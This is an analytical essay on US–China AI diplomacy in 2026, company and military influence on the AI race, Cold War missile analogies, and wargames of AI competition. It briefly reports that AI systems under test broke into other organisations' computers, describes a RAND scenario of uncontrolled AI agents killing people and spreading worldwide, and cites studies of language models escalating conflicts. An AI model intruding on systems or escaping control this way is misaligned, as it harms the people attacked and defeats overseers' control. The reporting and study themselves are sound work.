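Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* suggests that the model had made AI safety a more practical subject for both governments. Lizzi Lee of Asia Society, a contributor, reports that Chinese officials first suspected American hype. They later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese networks exposed. That gave China a reason to want common rules on misuse and communication in a crisis.

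The summit produced a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but on AI the two sides only discussed a possible safety protocol. Lee describes a division in Beijing between security hawks and officials who want faster development, although her clearest example concerns Nvidia's chips. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists hostile steps that American agencies took around the time of the visit. The State Department and the Treasury sanctioned Chinese companies. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese groups of stealing American AI on an industrial scale. Forty-eight hours before Trump landed, federal prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a Californian mayor of acting as a Chinese agent.

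An observer might read this as American agencies trying to wreck the summit, or as one government applying pressure before a negotiation. Either way, the leaders still met and set up the two boards. The lack of an AI agreement may be due more to a shortage of time than to opposition, because the danger that led China to take up the subject had emerged only weeks earlier.

The two governments went further in September, when Xi visited Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which is due to meet next by November. The White House did not explain what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

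The Chinese government described the talks differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said, the day before the White House announcement, that the two countries had already held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations. The table compares the two governments' accounts, including their accounts of the November meeting.

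| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| September | A new dialogue, to meet next by November | First talks on AI already held within the trade consultations |
| November | Humans must be involved in major military operations; "joint guardrails" to follow | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

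The difference in names may not matter much, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI and China could avoid it without rejecting anything of substance. The choice of officials probably matters more. Diplomats and security staff had run the Geneva talks, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the 2026 trade consultations. Bessent and He had more authority than the Geneva delegations and met more often, which made it easier to keep AI on the agenda. But neither man's staff specialised in testing AI models, and the consultations covered tariffs and chips as well as AI safety, so a dispute over one issue could hold up the others.

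Trump himself was one reason the September agreement was so thin. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. No senator or agency needed to stop him, so this part of the result supports the single-actor model.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, for about an hour. Press accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, so the leaders' meeting seems to have served as the exchange due by November.

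The following day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which leaves the scope unclear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese account in which Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, a broader statement that commits China to less.

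Trump went further the same day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he said the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails, but gave no details or date. A single actor might have made this change from September in response to new information, because technical failures had been spreading in the United States and had led Trump to replace his cyber director. Domestic politics might also explain it, because voters in both parties had shown their opposition to unlimited data-centre construction in that month's elections, in which the Republicans lost seats. The failures and the elections came within the same few weeks, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which of them moved him.

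The model in *The Ratification Premium* suggests that Trump could get guardrails accepted more easily than most presidents. He had promised to oppose "globalist regulation" of the technology, so senators might reasonably assume that he would accept limits only if he thought them safe. His acceptance is a weaker signal if he wanted a deal for other reasons. In Shenzhen, he also asked Xi to buy more from American farmers, and a president who hopes for farm sales might accept poor guardrails in exchange.

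His cabinet's divisions over China were mainly about chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling them to China, and Bessent wanted tighter limits. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures the next day, but the meeting went ahead. Bessent said afterwards that all officials were committed to following Trump's instructions, and that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement on human control.

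This division does not explain why the AI agreement had no text. Bessent was the main American supporter of tighter chip limits and was also in charge of the talks, and press reports name nobody in either government who was trying to stop the guardrails. Much stronger measures had open political support. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development, and several company leaders had asked for a slower pace in September.

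A lack of institutions fits the result better than internal divisions do. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two governments had agreed only in principle to explore a way to notify each other about AI incidents. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the newspaper that summits are valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to step into every dispute. Work also started slowly on trade, a subject both governments knew well. The Board of Trade first met on 13 November, six months after the leaders had agreed to create it.

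But two governments that did not trust each other might have produced the same result on purpose. A vague promise lets each leader look responsible without slowing his country's companies, and breaking it would have few consequences.

The incident channel should be easier to build than joint guardrails, so its success or failure would help tell these explanations apart. The two governments would each have to name an office that answers at any hour, and agree on a short list of events to report. This requires few experts and would not slow anyone's research. If they fail to set up the channel by mid-2027, lack of capacity will be a poor explanation, and unwillingness or quiet resistance from a security agency will look more likely.

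A government may decline to use a working communication channel during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. The Chinese side declined, although the two countries already had a secure line for such calls. China may have been showing its anger as a single actor would, or its defence minister may have lacked the authority to say anything until the party's leaders had decided what had happened. If the second explanation is right, a new telephone line for AI incidents would have the same problem.

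## Do companies and military services set the pace?

A telephone line for AI incidents would connect two governments, but companies train most of the systems they would discuss. In a single-actor scenario this matters little, because companies and armed services are the state's instruments and work at the speed it chooses. In the bureaucratic and two-level-game models they have their own goals, such as revenue, budgets and prestige, so they might push their government into a race it did not need, or slow down when its leaders wanted to win one.

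### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) treats this "missile gap" as a warning about AI. It cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, who wrote that a 1961 intelligence estimate gave the Soviet Union exactly four ICBMs when the United States had about forty. The declassified estimate actually gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, which would still have left the United States ahead, although the true number seems to have been close to four.

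Earlier estimates had varied with the interests of the services that made them. The Air Force, which would operate the new American ICBMs, gave the highest numbers. Army and Navy intelligence gave much lower ones, which officials sidelined. The lower numbers were closer to the truth, but the Army and Navy also had a motive for giving them, since ICBMs competed with their own programmes for money. Soviet secrecy and Khrushchev's boasting explain why a single actor might have overestimated the threat, but not why the services' estimates differed in line with their budget interests.

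The build-up continued after the mistake was corrected. *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) shows the United States going from 424 ICBMs in mid-1963 to 1,054 in mid-1967, while the Soviet Union went from 90 to 570. McNamara knew by then that the gap had been imaginary, but he reportedly told Kennedy that about 1,000 missiles was the smallest number Congress would accept. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, though nobody can say how much of the Soviet force was a response to the American one.

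Belfield and Ruhl conclude that governments should gather more intelligence on a rival before they start racing. They think claims about AI need special care because software is harder to check than missiles and easier to fake. They also concede that a race can be mistaken without being foolish. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared a German one, and could not have known that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Their reassurance about China is out of date, though. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl saw a comfortable American lead in AI, but in 2026 Graylin put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months.

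### Several warheads on one missile

In 1970 the United States deployed the first missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The Soviet Union followed about five years later. Critics feared that MIRVs would give an advantage to whoever fired first. If each warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying an enemy missile in its silo, an attacker with single-warhead missiles destroys an average of one enemy missile for every two it fires. With three warheads on each missile, it destroys an average of three for every two it fires.

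*The Origin of MIRV*, a case study that draws on Ted Greenwood's book *Making the MIRV* (1975), traces the idea to 1961 and 1962, when American planners had more targets than missiles, as the Pentagon's research director later told Congress. Officials often gave a different reason, that the United States needed MIRVs to get past Soviet missile defences. McNamara then found that MIRVs could also show that missile defences were futile and help him refuse the military's requests for more ICBMs, because the existing ones could now cover more targets. MIRVs were therefore partly a way to restrain the services, although they made the arms race more dangerous.

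In his 1967 speech on missile defences, McNamara spoke of "a kind of mad momentum" in the development of nuclear weapons, which is the theme of Miller and Arbatov's *Mad Momentum Redux?* The physicist Herbert York, who had directed Pentagon research, argued in 1972 that several separate programmes were leading to MIRVs, so stopping one of them would have changed little. *The Origin of MIRV* rejects York's argument. Soviet engineers had released a second vehicle from an orbiting spacecraft on missions to Venus in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union did not go on to build MIRVs at that time, because doing so required a demand for the weapon as well as the technical knowledge.

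York's argument may fit AI better than it fitted missiles. McNamara had authority over both the Air Force and the Navy, and in November 1964 defence officials told the Navy's missile office to add multiple warheads to a design that had lacked them. No American official has the same authority over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so if one company stops, the others can continue.

The test programme also gave diplomats a deadline. Other countries could watch test flights from a distance, but once testing ended, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. According to a 2016 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, an advisory committee told the Nixon administration that it could monitor a ban on further tests without inspectors. The post concludes that the government's wish to keep its freedom of action mattered more to the decision than domestic politics. On this evidence,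 the services and their contractors helped determine how long leaders had to decide, but the president made the choice.

### Services that said no

Armed services do not always want the newest weapon. Edmund Beard's *Developing the ICBM* (1976) describes how Air Force officers committed to bombers gave long-range missiles low priority for years. The table adds three cases from *The Origin of MIRV*. Two of them rely on Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government and had himself argued for cruise missiles.

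| Weapon | What the service wanted | Who pressed for the new weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | The Air Force preferred bombers | Civilian officials and scientific advisers | High priority from 1954 |
| MIRVs | The Joint Chiefs at first preferred one larger warhead | Senior Pentagon civilians | Deployed from 1970 |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | The Air Force kept cancelling them to protect its B-1 bomber | Garwin and others | Carter chose them over the B-1, which Reagan revived |
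| Small missile submarines | The Navy disliked them | The defense secretary's office | Never built |

The services resisted weapons that threatened the equipment or missions they valued most. Civilians usually won, though it could take years. This suggests that an air force might welcome AI that helps its pilots and resist AI that replaces them, even if the country's leaders wanted both.

Routine can also slow a service down, even when its leaders want speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals differ somewhat from its users'. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as an example of racing at the expense of safety. But according to Graylin, security approval for using a model in classified military work can take more than 12 months. He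 cites reports that the American military planned its recent operations against Iran with an Anthropic model that was 20 months old.

### Where the story of an AI race came from

American companies began warning of a Chinese lead in AI soon after the Chinese government published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in the field by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that made a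 similar argument against a California AI safety bill.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that people linked to the United States have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Transformer's article supports this claim but is not independent evidence, because its author based much of it on a paper she wrote with him.

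The companies' lobbying shows that they found the story useful, but it is harder to show that they caused American policy. Anthropic argued that beating China required tighter export controls, while Nvidia argued that it required looser ones. The Biden administration's policy was closer to Anthropic's view and the Trump administration's to Nvidia's, so the companies' influence depended on who was president. Politicians with no obvious stake in an AI company also repeat the story. Arbel and Tokson quote the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer warning that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere.

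Companies would have a reason to race even without China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

Those who think the contest is real can point to Chinese funding and plans. In 2024 China created a state fund worth about $47 billion for its chip industry. In its latest five-year plan, it promises to explore ways of developing general AI. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's main goal. Graylin, who wants a less confrontational American policy, accepts that the competition is real.

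This is good evidence of a contest over chips, markets and military uses, but weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence. Transformer points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI, and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power for one large project. Chinese AI companies also invest far less than American ones. But they might invest more if they could buy enough advanced chips, and a government would be unlikely to disclose a secret military programme in an economic plan. A forecaster should therefore treat a Chinese race to superintelligence as one possibility among several.

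The story of a race could also help to cause one. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of Trump's AI plan, which says that the United States is in a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. Putnam expected this kind of backlash when pressure comes from an adversary.

### When companies slowed down

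In 2026 some American companies resisted the government or chose a slower pace than the president wanted. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company would not lift its bans on using them for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

In February Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president compel companies to fill defence orders. Anthropic still refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would apply the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and that spring courts disagreed over whether the government could enforce the label while the case continued.

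The dispute counts against the simplest version of Model I, because a single actor would not need to threaten its own instruments. It also shows that one company's refusal can achieve little when a competitor is ready to replace it.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic found that AI systems they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, it said it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, said the company had paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

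Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September, two months after a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

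Trump disagreed with Amodei. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and he later said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

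Companies can therefore slow down without an order from the state, and even against a president's stated wishes. But these pauses are limited evidence, because they were mostly short and the companies had their own reasons to fix faults that could bring lawsuits or new regulation. Anthropic released a new model the day after it described its pause, and OpenAI began releasing one six days after its largest training run restarted. Trump may also have tolerated the pauses because they did the United States so little harm. He might react differently if a company stopped for a year while a Chinese competitor caught up.

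### Chinese companies and the PLA

Outsiders know less about whether a Chinese company could delay or refuse a government request. Graylin describes Chinese AI companies as fierce competitors that mostly choose their own strategies. Alibaba, for instance, gives models away to attract customers to its cloud computing business, and MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue abroad. He also says that the state can direct companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake, and that it recently pushed some leading ones to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

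Such pressure can slow a company. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. The state can also stop a company's plans abruptly. In November 2020 regulators suspended the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. A Chinese AI company could probably delay a training run quietly and blame technical problems, but a public refusal like Anthropic's would be much riskier.

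Even less is known about the PLA's dealings with AI companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a Georgetown University study, examines PLA contract notices and finds private companies and universities among the PLA's AI suppliers, alongside the large state-owned defence firms. The notices show what the PLA buys, but not whether a general could order a company to begin a large training run or whether the company could appeal to a civilian leader.

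The PLA may not need a developer's consent to use a model. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and adapt the models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had done this with Llama, from the American company Meta. A Chinese company that objected to military use would therefore have to stop publishing its best models, as well as refuse to sell them to the PLA.

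### How long a company's pause could last

If a company is L months ahead when it pauses, and a rival works at a fraction r of its normal speed during the pause, the rival catches up after L/r months. The table uses Graylin's higher estimate of three months for the American lead over China and an invented figure of one month for one American company's lead over another.

| Who pauses | Lead over the nearest rival still working | Rival keeps its normal speed | Rival slows to half speed |
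|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |
| All the leading American companies | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |

If the leader paused, its rivals might slow down too, because they learn from it. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek released a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, four months after OpenAI showed that the approach worked. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American advances, a pause in the United States would slow them down. But they could still study models already on sale, and companies that make their own discoveries would hardly slow down.

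A pause could therefore matter without an agreement between states if all the leading American companies joined it and used it for a specific task, such as repairing their security or testing a model. Even then, they might need the government's help, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Three to six months would probably not be enough to learn how to control superintelligence.

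Pressure to end the pause would grow as the lead shrank. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Investors might also object, and one American company that kept going could persuade the others to restart. If a Chinese model overtook the American ones, the president could threaten to use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth did, or give government contracts to whichever company was willing to continue.

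An agreement with China to pause would reduce this pressure, because American companies would have less reason to fear falling behind. The companies could not easily arrange such an agreement themselves, because Chinese officials would want to check that the pause was real, and no American company could let them inspect its data centres without its government's permission.

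## What simulation games show

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival's superintelligence, so researchers ask people to act out the decision in games. An organiser could test directly whether internal divisions matter by giving "the United States" to one team in some games, splitting it among players with different goals in others, and comparing how the games end. No published study seems to have done this with an AI scenario. The existing games provide weaker evidence because their designers chose how far to divide each country and did not vary it.

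### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams compete to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The paper covers 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Most teams have two or three people. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its researchers, without knowing what the other teams are choosing. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences, sometimes by rolling dice.

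The game separates each government from its companies but treats the government as one actor. No team plays the Senate, the Pentagon or a Chinese security agency.

The findings come from three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. A fourth researcher, who had run none of the games, used the forms to refresh the facilitators' memories and led the discussion that produced the findings. Most of the findings say that something happened "often" or "usually", and few give exact counts. They are good evidence of what can happen in such a game, but weaker evidence of how often it happens.

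### Elections and companies

Some findings suggest that a scenario writer should model the United States as more than one actor. Elections often disrupted the American team's strategy. The team sometimes used its actions to get its president or party re-elected, which left few for other goals because each team had only two actions every two years. After a change of president, it often abandoned its earlier strategy.

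The rules have the facilitator hold an American election every second turn and decide the result with dice, after allowing for conditions such as unemployment or foreign interference. The players still decide how to respond, but their responses may reveal more about them than about American politics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and existing agreements. They also say that players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways, and that even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

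The company teams often told governments that AI safety was vital while neglecting it in their own research. Some ignored it until the end of the game, or tried to get governments to pay for it. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones did. Even when the American government formed a partnership with a company, the company often kept the final say over whether to release its most advanced AI. A model that treats the United States as a single actor can't represent this, because the president might want to delay a release but have no power to do so.

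No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. The rules may have encouraged recklessness, since teams had fixed conditions for winning and nobody had to live with the consequences after the game ended. Real companies have been somewhat more cautious, at least with less powerful systems. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026.

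In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI together, defections were common. The facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity said no. Splitting a country into several players can make defections more common even if nobody becomes less honest. If each party has a 20 percent chance of defecting, independently of the others, a deal between two governments has a 36 percent chance of at least one defection. If two companies also have to comply, the chance rises to 59 percent.

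Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many of the defectors were governments and how many were companies. The distinction matters for the two-level game because a company's cheating may be involuntary defection by its government.

### National blocs and extra teams

Other findings support the single-actor model. American companies usually sided with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese government. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from getting advanced AI first. A single-actor analyst would expect these attacks from Fearon's argument about shifting power, and they did not depend on a quarrel between agencies.

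The American blocs were loose, however. Companies often wanted something in return for their help, such as favourable regulation, and some refused to develop autonomous weapons. The Chinese blocs were much tighter. The people playing the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and not told them to cooperate.

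In the early, unstructured games, the designers tried adding other teams. Teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern its development had few useful actions and tended not to change the outcome much. The designers think additional actors might make little difference in reality too, but they recommend a larger exercise to check.

This supports leaving bystanders out of a scenario, but not ratifiers or agencies, which can affect how a country governs AI. In any game where the leaders negotiated a halt agreement, a Senate team that could reject it would have an important action to take. Whether an extra team matters therefore depends partly on what the rules allow it to do.

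### Does China really play more consistently?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the Chinese team was generally more consistent and rational than the American team in trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If this were true of the real governments, a forecaster could reasonably model China as one actor and the United States as several, as many scenario writers already do.

The rules are a simpler explanation. The American team faces an election every four years, but the paper describes no Chinese equivalent, such as a succession crisis or a purge. When the American government tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators made it pass an extra check for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge, but they considered full nationalisation acceptable in China. So the game included domestic opposition in the United States and largely left it out in China.

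The players may also have had a simplified picture of China. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 7 in other European countries or Singapore, and 8 entirely online. The players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. Many also worked on AI risk or were training to do so. Someone who worries about AI safety and knows little about Chinese politics might well play China as a patient, unified country that takes safety seriously.

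China's actual policies have been less steady than the Chinese team's play. In 2023, for example, the government retreated on its generative AI rules. The finding that the Chinese team was more consistent would be more convincing if specialists on Chinese politics had played the Chinese roles, or if the team had remained more consistent after the designers gave it political troubles of its own.

### The National Security Council in a room

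RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises divide the American government much further. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, a web page about the programme, reports hundreds of simulations so far. In the versions described here, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and leads them through a two-hour crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. At the end, they recommend a response to the president.

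*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and other machines and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, but nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that the attack was carried out by AI agents that are beyond anyone's control and have spread around the world.

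Of the 50 places across the four groups, current or former government principals filled 7, government staff filled 10, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33. The third group had one government staff member and 11 analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government.

The participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to stop it from spreading. They thought the United States could not prepare to confront China while cooperating closely with it. They also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications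 and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over.

A single rational actor would also change its response as its beliefs about the attacker changed, so this result is compatible with Model I. But the exercise leaves out much of what the other models would predict. One expert briefs all the participants together, and in the second turn the scenario tells them who the attacker is. In a real crisis, the NSA might blame China while an AI company suspected its own model, and each might keep some of its evidence from the other. In Jost's terms, the exercise gives every group an integrated system, whether or not the real government would have one.

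### Did disagreement follow office?

Smith and colleagues record several disagreements but do not say which offices the participants on each side represented. In the Robot Insurgency runs, for example, some participants wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. A reader cannot tell whether the defense secretaries tended to take one side and the treasury secretaries the other.

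*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, which produced a clearer split among participants. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, an American company claims to have reached it already and asks for government support. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American research or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

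Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, so even those who wanted to act fastest expected routines to hinder them, as the organisational model predicts.

RAND's summary of Two Moonshots attributes these differences to participants' beliefs about AI and does not mention their offices. This resembles Rhodes's finding that ideas explained the US Navy's fleet better than its officers' interests did. But the summary is only weak evidence against the claim that officials' views follow from their jobs, because RAND asked for "light roleplay". In Robot Insurgency, participants represented the interests of their assigned office but were not bound by them. A participant playing the commerce secretary could recommend giving all AI testing to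 the NSA without losing any staff, money or influence, all of which were at stake for the real officials who fought over the 2026 executive order.

The effects of experience and office are also hard to separate. Two of the four Robot Insurgency groups included current or former senior officials playing roles they knew well. If a former defense official plays the defense secretary and recommends a military response, the recommendation might come from the role or from a career in the Pentagon. Organisers could distinguish the two by asking participants for their views in advance, assigning offices at random, and checking whether participants moved towards the position expected of their office.

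RAND did not design the exercises to answer this question. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, writes that they are meant to prepare for a crisis, not predict one. They also show only one side of a crisis. In Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots, nobody plays China, so the participants cannot discover that Chinese officials disagree with each other too.

RAND also has data from newer exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. Comparing the three countries might show whether coalition governments respond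 differently from a strong presidency, but one exercise per country is far too few to tell.

### A committee against a computer program

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a cyber exercise between a group of people and a single AI agent. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, Democrats and Republicans from two House committees played Washington. The agent, which CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. Many written scenarios have a similar imbalance, with one government portrayed as many people and the other as a single actor, but here the single actor was literally one agent. With this setup, it would be no surprise if one side behaved more consistently than the other.

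In the tabletop exercises behind AI 2027, people play both the United States and China. Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, drew on about 25 of these exercises when writing the scenario. Players take roles such as the American president, the head of the leading American company, the Chinese leadership and the AI systems. The president and the company are therefore separate actors, as they are in the written scenario.

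No compiled record of how these games ended seems to be public, so nobody outside the project can check whether games with more American players ended differently. The games also helped shape the AI 2027 scenario, so if they tended to end as it does, that would not be independent support for its forecast.

| Exercise | Number of runs | Who plays the United States | Who plays China |
|---|---|---|---|
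| Intelligence Rising | 43 | One government team and one or more company teams | One government team and usually a company team |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Members of the Principals Committee | Nobody |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Members of the Principals Committee | Nobody |
| Red Kraken | 1 | Politicians from both parties | One AI agent |
| AI 2027 exercises | About 25 before publication | Several players, including the president and a company head | The Chinese leadership |

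The exercises also differ in their stories, lengths, players and rules, and the two RAND scenarios have no opponent who can react. Comparing their endings would therefore reveal little about the effect of dividing a state.

### Experiments on individuals and groups

Psychologists and political scientists have compared individuals with groups more carefully, although not in AI scenarios. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons from experiments where people could cooperate or compete, many of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Groups generally competed more with other groups than individuals did with other individuals. A team of three playing "China" might therefore race more readily than one person would, even if all three had the same goals.

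*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Kertzer and colleagues, reports three large experiments in which people made foreign policy choices alone, in groups with a leader or in groups of equals. The experiments tested for habits of thought that make conflict more likely, such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. Neither kind of group was significantly less prone to these habits than individuals were. An analyst studying such errors can therefore treat a group as one person with little loss of accuracy. But members of these groups were not competing for budgets or votes, so the experiments did not test the conflicts of interest at the centre of Model III.

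There is also evidence on the two-level game. Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton found in *Looking Tough* (1979) that negotiators bargained more aggressively when the people they represented were watching, and that the two sides got worse joint results. If this applies to governments, domestic pressure could damage a deal even when it does not prevent one. The effect might be weaker for experienced diplomats, who know how to explain a compromise to people at home.

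Language models would make such experiments much cheaper. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models play eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. A single agent played each country, so the experiment could not show what effect internal divisions would have had.

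*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the decisions of national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis with those of language models. In some runs a model decided for the whole team at once, and in others it first wrote out a discussion among the team's members. The choice of method affected the results. But the simulated discussions were poor, and the researchers complained of their "farcical harmony", which makes them a bad substitute for debate within a divided government. Newer models may argue more convincingly, but researchers would need to check the simulated discussions against real meetings before relying on them.

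### How to test it

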